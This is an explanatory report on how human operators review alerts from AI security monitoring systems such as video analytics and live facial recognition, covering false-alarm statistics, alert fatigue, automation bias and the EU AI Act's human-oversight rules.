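# Human oversight of AI-assisted security monitoring: does it work in practice?

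## How AI alerts reach an operator and how the human check can fail

Security monitoring means watching a place, a crowd or a computer network for signs of trouble, such as an intruder, a weapon or a wanted person. Guards and camera operators used to do nearly all of this watching, but there is now far more to watch than they can manage. The world has more than a billion installed surveillance cameras, according to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), and in a traditional monitoring centre one operator faces dozens of video streams at once. Software therefore does a growing share of the initial watching. Video analytics software flags preset events in camera footage, such as someone climbing a fence or a bag left unattended. Number-plate readers and face recognition systems compare passing cars and faces with lists of wanted vehicles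 and people. When one of these systems detects a possible event or match, it sends an alert, and a person decides whether to act.

That person is the operator, and in this field "human oversight" mostly means the operator's decision. Police forces and lawmakers present this oversight as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, and the EU's AI Act legally requires it for systems classed as high-risk. But the operator acts late in the process, and much of what the human check can catch depends on the earlier steps.

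### From the camera to the guard

Monitoring software picks out items in camera footage, such as a moving shape, a face or a number plate, and scores each one for how closely it resembles what the system looks for. The score is not a probability, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is right. The system sends an alert when a score is above a set threshold. The supplier or a manager usually sets this threshold, and the operator on shift seldom does. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology briefing office, some British police forces use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for live facial recognition, which compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. POST says the software discards any lower score. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum of 0.64 for London's Metropolitan Police. A lower threshold catches more real events but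 raises more false alarms.

What happens above the threshold varies by product. *Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a design for camera surveillance in which the software uploads a clip of five to ten seconds, notifies the user and opens a record with an empty field for the user's verdict. The verdicts are then used as training data, which is meant to reduce later false alarms, so an operator who hurriedly closes a real event as "false" also gives the model a wrong training example.

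In large installations, the alert may join a queue, which other software may sort before anyone sees it. This sorting is most developed in computer security centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the research on it into filtering, triage (ranking by urgency), correlation (grouping related alerts) and the use of generative AI to add context. Filtering saves analysts time, but if the filter wrongly removes an alert, no analyst ever checks it.

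A person then reviews the alert. This may be someone at the vendor, since some suppliers of gun-detection software have their own staff examine each image before the customer receives it, or an operator in the customer's control room, with the clip on one screen and live cameras on the others. The operator can dismiss the alert, look further (move a camera, replay the footage, call someone on site) or pass it on by radio or telephone to guards or police. The guard or police officer who arrives can act as another check if the message leaves room for doubt. They may respond differently to "possible intruder, rear fence, one person, unclear" than to "intruder at rear fence".

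The steps from alert to police action are unusually well documented for live facial recognition. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) governs a pilot on the railways in and around London. The system shows the face from the camera beside the watchlist picture. An operator or an "engagement officer" on the ground compares the two, considers the system's performance, the conditions and their own training, decides whether to approach the person, and records the decision in the software. The policy forbids action on an alert alone. An officer or staff member must assess the situation, and the conversation with the person counts towards the decision. The reviewer may be beside the officer who makes the stop or far away. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the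 Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and monitored them remotely while officers in the street made the stops.

Human reviewers, however many there are, receive only the events that score above the software's alert threshold. They can stop a false alarm, but they cannot catch an event that scored too low unless someone is also watching the cameras. The British Transport Police policy defines a missed match as a listed person who passes through the zone without an alert, and warns that busier places may produce more missed matches and more false alerts.

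### Why most alerts can be false

Whether an operator's day consists mainly of real events or mainly of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate: how often the event occurs among everything the system examines. Intrusions and weapons are rare. The quantity that the operator experiences is alert precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and it follows from Bayes' theorem:

alert precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

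Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of real events that trigger an alert) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that trigger one). The formula divides the correct alerts by all alerts.

Suppose the warehouse system examines 10,000 events a day, of which 2 are real intrusions (a base rate of 0.0002), and catches 95% of the intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags on average 1.9 real intrusions and about 100 of the 9,998 harmless events each day. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then about 2% of 102 alerts. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, there are about 10 false alarms and 12 alerts a day, and precision rises to about 16%. The table adds a third case and shows how long an operator needs to review the alerts at three minutes each.

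| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alerts a day | Alert precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | about 2% | about 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.9 | about 16% | about 36 minutes |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.9 | about 66% | about 9 minutes |

A buyer who reads "95% detection, 1% false alarms" on a data sheet would probably not guess that 98 alerts in 100 will be wrong. Even if the system caught every intrusion, precision in the first row would still be only about 2%, because there are 9,998 harmless events and only 2 real intrusions. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could flag only about one harmless event in 5,300. The table also makes raising the threshold look better than it is, because it holds detection at 95% throughout, whereas a higher threshold on the same software would also miss some real intrusions. Reducing false alarms without that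 loss takes better software, better cameras or a more sensible choice of what to look for.

Five hours is also an average, and alerts do not arrive evenly. Wind, moving shadows, birds and vegetation near the lens set off video analytics in bursts. If a storm brings 40 alerts in an hour, they take two hours to review, and the last one waits about an hour before anyone opens it.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions, each touching ten records. Grouped by ten, the records amount to 100,000 events, 2 of them intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its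 alerts to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, the site's only security officer would receive 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alerts would be real. By then, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The inputs were assumptions, as Axelsson made clear, but the conclusion holds under large changes to them as long as intrusions stay rare.

A false-alarm rate also depends on the number it is divided by. The warehouse's 100 false alarms are 1% of its 10,000 events. If each event lasts a hundred video frames, they are 0.01% of a million frames, but the operator's workload is the same. In live facial recognition, the usual denominator is every face that passes the camera. On 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran the system in North End, Croydon, and received nine alerts, one of which (11%) was false. The force reports a false-alert rate of 0.01% because it divides the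 one false alert by an estimated 7,720 faces.

Two deployments with the same false-alert rate per face scanned can therefore differ greatly in the share of their alerts that are correct. According to POST, ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false. BBC News, in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025), reported the force's own rate for that period as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a report in the newspaper Metro. That is also a rate of about 0.0003%, yet more than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct. A single alert is far too few to measure precision or to show that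 the railway system is worse. The base rate is a likelier explanation. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in 2026 mostly held 17,000 to 18,000 people, while the British Transport Police policy describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand, so fewer passers-by would have been on them.

Both figures are legitimate. A member of the public can use the rate per face to judge how likely the system is to flag them wrongly on one walk past the camera. For the operator, and for a person an officer has just stopped, the rate per alert is more useful because it measures how often alerts are wrong. South West Londoner, a local news site, used the rate per alert when it reported, from the force's deployment records, that false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 0.56% is much higher than the 0.0003% because it is a share of alerts, while the 0.0003% is a share of faces scanned.

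### Fatigue, bias and wandering attention

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond to alerts more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all after receiving many false or unimportant ones. *The consequences of false alerts* (SecuritySA, 2019), a column by a security consultant, describes control rooms where the alarm system produced several alarms a second, and stand-alone systems that staff had switched off or moved to a corner, out of the way. At one site, the operator had to log every false alert, which took virtually the whole shift and left no time to watch the cameras. These are one practitioner's recollections, without counts, and they probably lean towards the worst sites.

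Alert fatigue is partly a reasonable response to alerts that are nearly always false. In the first row of the table, an operator who closed every alert unopened would be right 98 times in 100, while each careful review takes three minutes and nearly always finds nothing. Dismissing every alert is a mistake only because the rare correct one matters so much more than the others. Axelsson drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false, though he noted that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. He also repeated burglars' advice from the 1940s that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when the staff have grown used to false alarms.

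Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, the person misses an event because the system did not flag it, as when a camera operator overlooks an intruder who is visible on screen. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong alert or instruction despite available contrary evidence, as when an officer detains someone after a face match although the person's height, age or documents do not fit.

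In Skitka's first experiment, eighty students carried out simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told everyone that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right, but students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

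The students relied on the aid even though they put its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so too much trust does not fully explain their reliance. Those who had the aid also did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. The aid helped on the many events it got right and hurt on the few it got wrong, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch. These were students at a desktop simulator, and experienced guards may behave differently. Later experiments used alarms and X-ray images closer to security work.

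Operators are most likely to stop checking alerts carefully when a system is reliable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that it is rational to pay less attention to a system that performs well, and that a long run without bad consequences leads to what psychologists call learned carelessness. They also describe an anchoring effect, in which someone who sees the system's answer before forming a view tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. A face-match alert seems well suited to cause this. The British Transport Police's system shows officers the two pictures along with information about why the person may be of interest, so an officer who has just read about a serious offence may be more inclined to see a match. This is an inference from the system's design, not a finding about the force's officers.

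Even when the alerts are good, the human check can fail because people watching for rare signals get worse at it over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In experiments Norman Mackworth reported in 1948, performance fell after the first half hour. A break, a telephone call or feedback on results reduced or removed the decline, but urging the watchers to pay attention did not (Klein and Feltmate, *The vigilance decrement*, 2025). Researchers still disagree about what declines. The watcher may become less able to tell a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for stretches at a time. The difference matters in a control room because a lower bar for reporting would help a reluctant watcher but not one who has stopped looking.

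Specialists may sustain their performance better than other operators. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) gave novices, generalists and specialists in surveillance a camera-watching task. The participants detected half of the target behaviours. The performance of novices and generalists declined over time, whereas that of specialists stayed level for the first hour and then improved.

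Video analytics partly relieves operators of this long watching. But when a system raises few alerts, operators spend most of the shift waiting for one, and they have to stay attentive while they wait. Twelve alerts a day is an average of one every two hours, and about one in six is real.

Alert fatigue leads operators to give the system's alerts too little weight and miss real events, while automation bias leads them to trust the system too much and let its errors through. Both can occur in the same control room. For example, a site may run fence analytics with 2% precision alongside a number-plate reader that is nearly always right, and the same operator may dismiss alerts from the first and accept alerts from the second without checking.

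A single system can produce both alert fatigue and omission errors, because its alerts are far less reliable than its silence. Axelsson calculated the reliability of both. In the warehouse example, 98 of every 100 alerts are wrong. Silence is wrong about once in 99,000 events, since the system misses only one intrusion every ten days among nearly 10,000 silent events a day. An operator who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts, which is alert fatigue, and trust the silence, which makes omission errors more likely. Both responses fit the statistics, but together they can cause the operator to miss every real intrusion.

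For the same reason, no threshold setting solves both problems. A lower threshold floods the operator with alerts. A higher one makes alerts more believable, so commission errors become more likely, and it leaves more events unflagged, so omissions increase too. According to the SecuritySA column, users may never learn of the events a desensitised system misses, whereas everyone in the room notices a false alarm.

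### What a working check would do

Requiring a person to review every alert leaves open what the review should achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish levels of ambition. At the lowest, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At a higher level, the human detects and overrides the system's errors. The highest level is synergy, in which the human and system together do better than either would alone. This requires the human to leave the system's correct outputs in place as well as catch the wrong ones.

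Human review of security alerts works when operators catch the system's errors, keep the real events, and have enough time and authority to act. The first two have to be measured together, because a useless check can score perfectly on either one. An operator who dismisses every alert stops all the false alarms, and one who forwards every alert loses no real event that the system flagged.

A good operator at the warehouse with the 1% false-alarm rate might stop 95% of the false alarms and forward 90% of the correct alerts. Guards would then go out about seven times a day instead of 102, and about one trip in four would find an intruder instead of one in fifty. But the site would respond to only about 86% of intrusions, compared with the 95% the software flags, so it would miss roughly one more intrusion every five days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wasted trip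 and of a missed intruder. Where armed police respond to alerts, a false alarm that gets through may be worse than a missed intrusion. The value of having a human check every alert depends on the shares of false alarms stopped and correct alerts forwarded, which few organisations are likely to know.

The human check can also fail by coming too late. Response time runs from the event through the software's processing, the queue, the review and the message to the arrival of someone who can act. If an alert about someone climbing a fence waits forty minutes in the queue, even an accurate verdict comes too late to stop a burglary. Live facial recognition allows much less time, since the person is walking away. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure first harms an overseer's grasp of the situation and, in extreme cases, removes the power to intervene. Staffing matters here as much as skill.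 The British Transport Police policy requires enough trained staff to respond to alerts, and warns that too large a watchlist may produce more alerts than the available officers can handle.

It is harder to tell from outside whether an operator has real authority. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation and the options (epistemic access), be able to decide and follow through, which exhaustion or tedium can prevent (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A control room could have subtler ones, for example if operators may dismiss alerts but must justify each dismissal in writing, while forwarding an alert requires no justification. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who foresee trouble explaining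 an override will sometimes not make one, even when they know they should.

Gaube and colleagues add conditions that a manager can check at the operator's desk. The relevant information must be available, the operator must be able to notice it and must interpret it correctly, and intervening must be permitted and practical at that moment. If an operator sees only a ten-second clip and not the minute before it, the relevant information isn't available, no matter how alert the operator is.

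The two frameworks differ in what they count as success. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer by the four conditions, but leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. An organisation can document most of the conditions with training certificates, an override button and a shift plan, and its operators may still pass on wrong matches or close real alerts. The conditions are best used to explain why a check fails, while evidence that it fails should come from counting the errors operators catch and the real events they dismiss.

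## What the EU AI Act requires and which security systems it covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and imposes few requirements on most other systems. A control room's software may therefore be subject to detailed oversight rules or almost none, depending on its class. The Act does not govern deployments by the British police forces described above, because they are outside the EU.

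The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a warehouse company buys fence analytics, the software firm is the provider and the warehouse company is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, defines "operator" as a provider, deployer, importer or other business in the supply chain. The Act describes the person at the screen as someone to whom the deployer assigns oversight, not as an operator.

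### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", and it does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or how many real events an overseer may dismiss.

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider of face recognition software can expect some customers to treat a match as proof of identity, so its oversight measures have to allow for that.

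Under Article 14(3), the provider can build an oversight measure into the product, such as a screen that blocks the message to the guards until the operator has entered a verdict. Instead or as well, the provider can specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a maximum number of alerts per person per hour. Written instructions can therefore satisfy part of the provider's duty. Article 14 does not oblige the provider to check that deployers follow them, although the Act's separate rules on monitoring after sale require the provider to collect information from the product's use.

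Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The examples from security work in the right-hand column below are not in the Act.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example at a security desk |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance | Knowing that the fence camera works badly in fog, and noticing when alerts stop arriving |
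| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Knowing that a face-match alert can colour one's own comparison |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knowing that a score of 0.64 is not a 64% chance of a match |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Closing an alert or calling back a patrol |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Suspending watchlist matching after a run of wrong matches |

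The provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty is to make oversight possible, and how well an operator oversees the system depends on the deployer and the operator.

Clause (b) is worded more weakly than its neighbours. Clause (c) concerns *correct* interpretation, whereas clause (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware that they may over-rely on the system. An operator who knows about automation bias has the awareness clause (b) calls for, even if they accept every wrong match. On a narrow reading, a paragraph in the manual and a training slide might be enough. Awareness alone may do little to prevent over-reliance. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, students knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

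Article 14 mentions automation bias but not alert fatigue. An operator who closes every alert without opening it is formally using the power to disregard the system's output under clause (d). The general duty to monitor the system under clause (a) might cover this case, but the drafters plainly had in mind operators who trust the system too much. With video analytics that have 2% precision, operators are at least as likely to trust the system too little.

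### The two-person check and its exemption

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the two may work for different organisations, one of them may be the person using the system, and an automatic log entry may be enough to record their verifications. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, which may affect whether two checkers do better than one.

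Article 12(3) requires these systems to log at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and, under point (d), who verified the result. The names make it possible to trace responsibility for a wrong stop. But the log does not have to include the reviewers' verdicts or the time they took, so a minimal log would not show how many wrong matches the reviewers stopped or how many correct ones they rejected. Providers may record more, and anyone who wants to evaluate the check will need that extra data.

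The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. On the plain wording, a police chief cannot make that judgement alone. The case for the exemption is strongest in live operations, where a second review takes seconds that officers may not have. But police and border authorities are the main users of remote biometric identification, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

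It is hard to trace how far member states have used the exemption, because Article 14(5) does not require them to notify the European Commission, although Article 5(5) requires this for national rules that permit live facial recognition by police. The exemption has little effect for now, because the check does not apply until December 2027, and governments can still legislate before then.

A police force exempt from the two-person check must still follow the rest of Article 14. Article 5(3) also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that rests solely on the output of a live system, and Article 26(10) applies the same rule to later searches through recorded footage. An exempt force therefore still needs human judgement before it acts against someone, but one person's judgement is enough.

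### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the organisation that runs the control room to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements address several of the weaknesses that Sterz and colleagues describe, such as an overseer without real power to intervene, but they are general. The Act sets no staffing ratio, shift length or maximum alert load, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. If the warehouse were covered, its manager would have to decide whether one guard with five hours of alerts to review and a gate to watch had "necessary support".

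The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. The definition of a serious incident that Osborne Clarke reproduces includes breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful detention after a false match could qualify. Police deployers do not have to disclose sensitive operational data in these reports. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how they will carry out human oversight.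 Critical infrastructure systems are exempt from that assessment.

Article 26(10) covers biometric searches carried out after the fact, such as running a suspect's face through recorded footage. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), police need permission from a judge or a similar authority for a targeted search, meaning one to find out where a known suspect is or was, such as running a robbery suspect's face against footage from nearby transport hubs. Police may apply beforehand or within 48 hours of starting, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the linked personal data. They do not need permission for an initial search to find out who an unknown suspect is, for example by comparing the face of an attacker on camera with police databases after a stabbing.

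That distinction protects people less than it may seem to. A search for a name needs no prior authorisation, although it is the step at which software can first draw an uninvolved person into an investigation. Police still may not search without a link to a specific offence, threat or missing person, and they must document each use in the police file and report annually to the regulators. The European Commission says the ban on decisions based solely on the output applies in addition to Article 14.

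Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk class. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, and added that providers and deployers do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Its preamble cites the burden on smaller companies as a reason. The change weakens one of the few parts of the Act that apply to every control room using AI, and the only training duty that many of them have under it.

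Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. Fines for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7%. The Act sets no EU-wide fine for breaching Article 4, which leaves any penalty to national law. Each member state also decides how far its regulator can fine public authorities, so fines may do little to deter police forces in some countries.

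### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products under EU product-safety law. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national regulators. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, describes the core requirements as unchanged, and the text of Article 14 is the same as in 2024. The amendment lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, where equivalent product-safety rules exist, but not for Annex III uses.

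Regulators therefore cannot yet enforce Article 14 against security systems, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules also apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, the starting date applies to the type and model, not to each unit. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a face recognition model in November 2027, it can go on selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. The preamble does not specify whether retraining the underlying model is a significant design change, so the position of software that suppliers update regularly is unclear. A deployer that only lowers the system's threshold probably has not changed the design, even if the lower threshold causes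 many more false alarms.

The Act as first adopted required systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design had not changed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law-firm summary, says it is unclear whether the amendment delays the dates for public authorities. These authorities include police forces, so some existing face recognition systems may run for several more years before Article 14 applies to them.

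### Which security systems count as high-risk

Annex III is a closed list, so a security system that is neither on it nor part of a regulated product falls outside Article 14, however serious its mistakes might be. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, show how it reads the list. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the classifications below are provisional. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

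Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and that the duty of human oversight follows from the classification. A provider can, for example, exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it must document and register the exemption and cannot claim it for a system that profiles people. Under the draft, connected programs can also count as a single system. If one program produces face-match alerts and another sorts them before an operator sees any, the two are a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision about a person.

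| Security system | Status in the draft guidelines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face search with cameras on walls or ceilings | High-risk, where the Act does not ban it | Remote biometric identification |
| Face scan at a stadium entrance against a list of banned visitors | Not high-risk | People step in front of the camera, so the identification is not remote |
| Number-plate reader | Generally not high-risk | Looks for vehicles and uses no biometric data |
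| Detection of weapons or suspicious parcels | Generally not high-risk | Looks for objects |
| Detection of running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Generally not high-risk | Does not identify anyone |
| Body-camera software that infers aggression from posture, gait and face | High-risk | Emotion recognition |
| Gunshot sensor | Generally not high-risk | Works on sounds |
| Thermal camera that detects trespassers on railway tracks | Not high-risk | Detects only that someone is there |
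| Surveillance tower that flags people near a border so that patrols respond | High-risk | Detects people for border control |
| Detection of intrusions into a computer network | Not high-risk | Serves cybersecurity only |

Most of the video analytics that fill an operator's queue are thus outside Article 14. Weapon detection seems to be left out simply because Annex III does not list it. The draft explains that the police and biometric categories mainly cover AI that is applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions, but this is a weak reason to exclude weapon detection, because an alert about a gun may send armed officers towards a particular person. The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions to Annex III by delegated act.

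The Act restricts police more tightly when they use facial recognition live than when they use it on recorded footage. They may use live remote biometric identification in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed serious offences. Live systems that fit one of these exceptions are high-risk, as are systems that search recorded footage and systems that private companies run on their own premises.

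In the stadium example, the classification depends on the phrase "without their active involvement". The system is high-risk if cameras in the stadium walls record a fight and the club later compares the faces with a database, but not if a camera at the entrance compares each arriving fan with a list of banned supporters, because fans actively step in front of it. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to a fenced area at a public event where visitors stand in a marked zone and face a scanner that checks them against a list of terrorism suspects. A notice alone would not be enough, since people have to take part consciously.

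A false match at a gate does much the same harm as a false match from a ceiling camera. The person may be turned away or handed to the police in front of a crowd, yet the Act requires no two-person check and imposes no Article 14 duty. Tens of thousands of people can pass through one stadium's gates in an afternoon, so false matches are likely even if the rate per face is low. The Act's preamble justifies leaving out systems that verify identity on the grounds that they have only a minor effect on people's rights. That argument fits an employee who unlocks an office door with their face much better than a fan who is checked against a blacklist and can refuse the check only by missing the event.

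The distinction between detecting behaviour and recognising emotion is equally fine. Software that judges from posture and facial movement whether someone is likely to start a fight is high-risk, but software that only detects a fighting stance is not. Under the Act's preamble, recognising an obvious gesture counts as emotion recognition only when the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. The class depends on the provider's stated purpose, including in its sales material, so two products that raise nearly the same alert could be classed differently if one is advertised as detecting "raised arms" and the other as detecting "aggression".

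Border control has the broadest rule. Any AI system that public authorities use to detect people for border or migration control is high-risk, even if it identifies nobody. The draft's examples include satellite imagery, towers and drones that trigger a patrol, and sensors that detect people hidden in vehicles. The vehicle sensors do not qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks because their alerts lead directly to operational action. The same could be said of most intrusion alarms, but Article 14 covers a thermal camera that sends a patrol to a border and not one that sends a guard to a railway line. The two-person check applies to the border camera only if it also identifies people biometrically.

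### Perimeter alarms at critical infrastructure

Annex III also covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A perimeter alarm at a waterworks or power plant seems to qualify, but the draft guidelines are inconsistent on this point.

Under paragraph 184, a component is a safety component if it detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage, and thereby directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An alarm that detects a saboteur at the fence fits that description. But paragraph 185 excludes components designed solely to prevent "any damages caused by third parties". A saboteur is a third party, so this rules out the alarm. Yet the list of high-risk examples for electricity supply includes AI for physical perimeter protection, such as cameras, radar and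 drone control that directly protect the infrastructure.

The word "solely" could reconcile these passages, since a camera that also detects fires or workers too close to live equipment does more than guard against third parties. But the electricity example mentions no such additional function. An example for heating supply makes the passages harder to reconcile, because the European Commission puts patrol robots outside the high-risk class on the grounds that they can detect problems but not intervene. The same is true of a camera on a fence.

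The July 2026 amendment came after the draft and does not settle the conflict. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, with no exception for harm caused by third parties. A supplier of perimeter alarms to power companies would be unwise to rely on paragraph 185 until the Commission resolves the conflict.

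Even on the wider reading, the rule covers few sites, because it applies only where a member state has formally identified the organisation as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. That excludes the warehouse in the earlier example, as well as shops, schools and ordinary offices. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

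### What still binds the systems outside Article 14

Data protection law applies to many security systems that the AI Act does not regulate, because footage of an identifiable person is personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and prosecutors, requires member states to ban such decisions where they harm or significantly affect a person, unless the law authorises them with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention.

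These provisions apply only when no human is really involved, so a company can try to escape them by having someone click "confirm". Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidance on the GDPR, to count as human involvement, the reviewer must exercise meaningful oversight and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A guard who must forward every alert would not meet this standard.

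In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU further limited the ways to avoid the rule on automated decisions in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies could avoid the rule, because SCHUFA made no decision and a human made the one at the bank.

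Under this reasoning, a security alert could itself count as a decision if operators almost always act on it and the consequences for the person are serious. This would extend a ruling about credit to security. A high acceptance rate also does not prove that operators fail to check alerts. If 99% of a number-plate reader's alerts are correct, a careful operator will accept 99% of them. A court would need to know whether operators rejected the wrong alerts.

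The Court gave its most detailed account of human review in the passenger-data case (C-817/19) of June 2022. An EU directive requires states to compare airline passengers' data with police databases and with criteria for suspicious travel, and to have a person review every match. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were wrong matches. Alert precision was therefore at most 17%, close to the 16% in the middle row of the warehouse table.

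The Court upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it. States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must document their work so that others can check that it was lawful. When a reviewer's result differs from the system's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because a reviewer who cannot find out why the system flagged someone cannot review the match properly. The judgment directly governs only passenger data, but it is a likely model for other mass-screening systems because it rests on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. Its description of what a reviewer needs is also more concrete than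 Article 14's.

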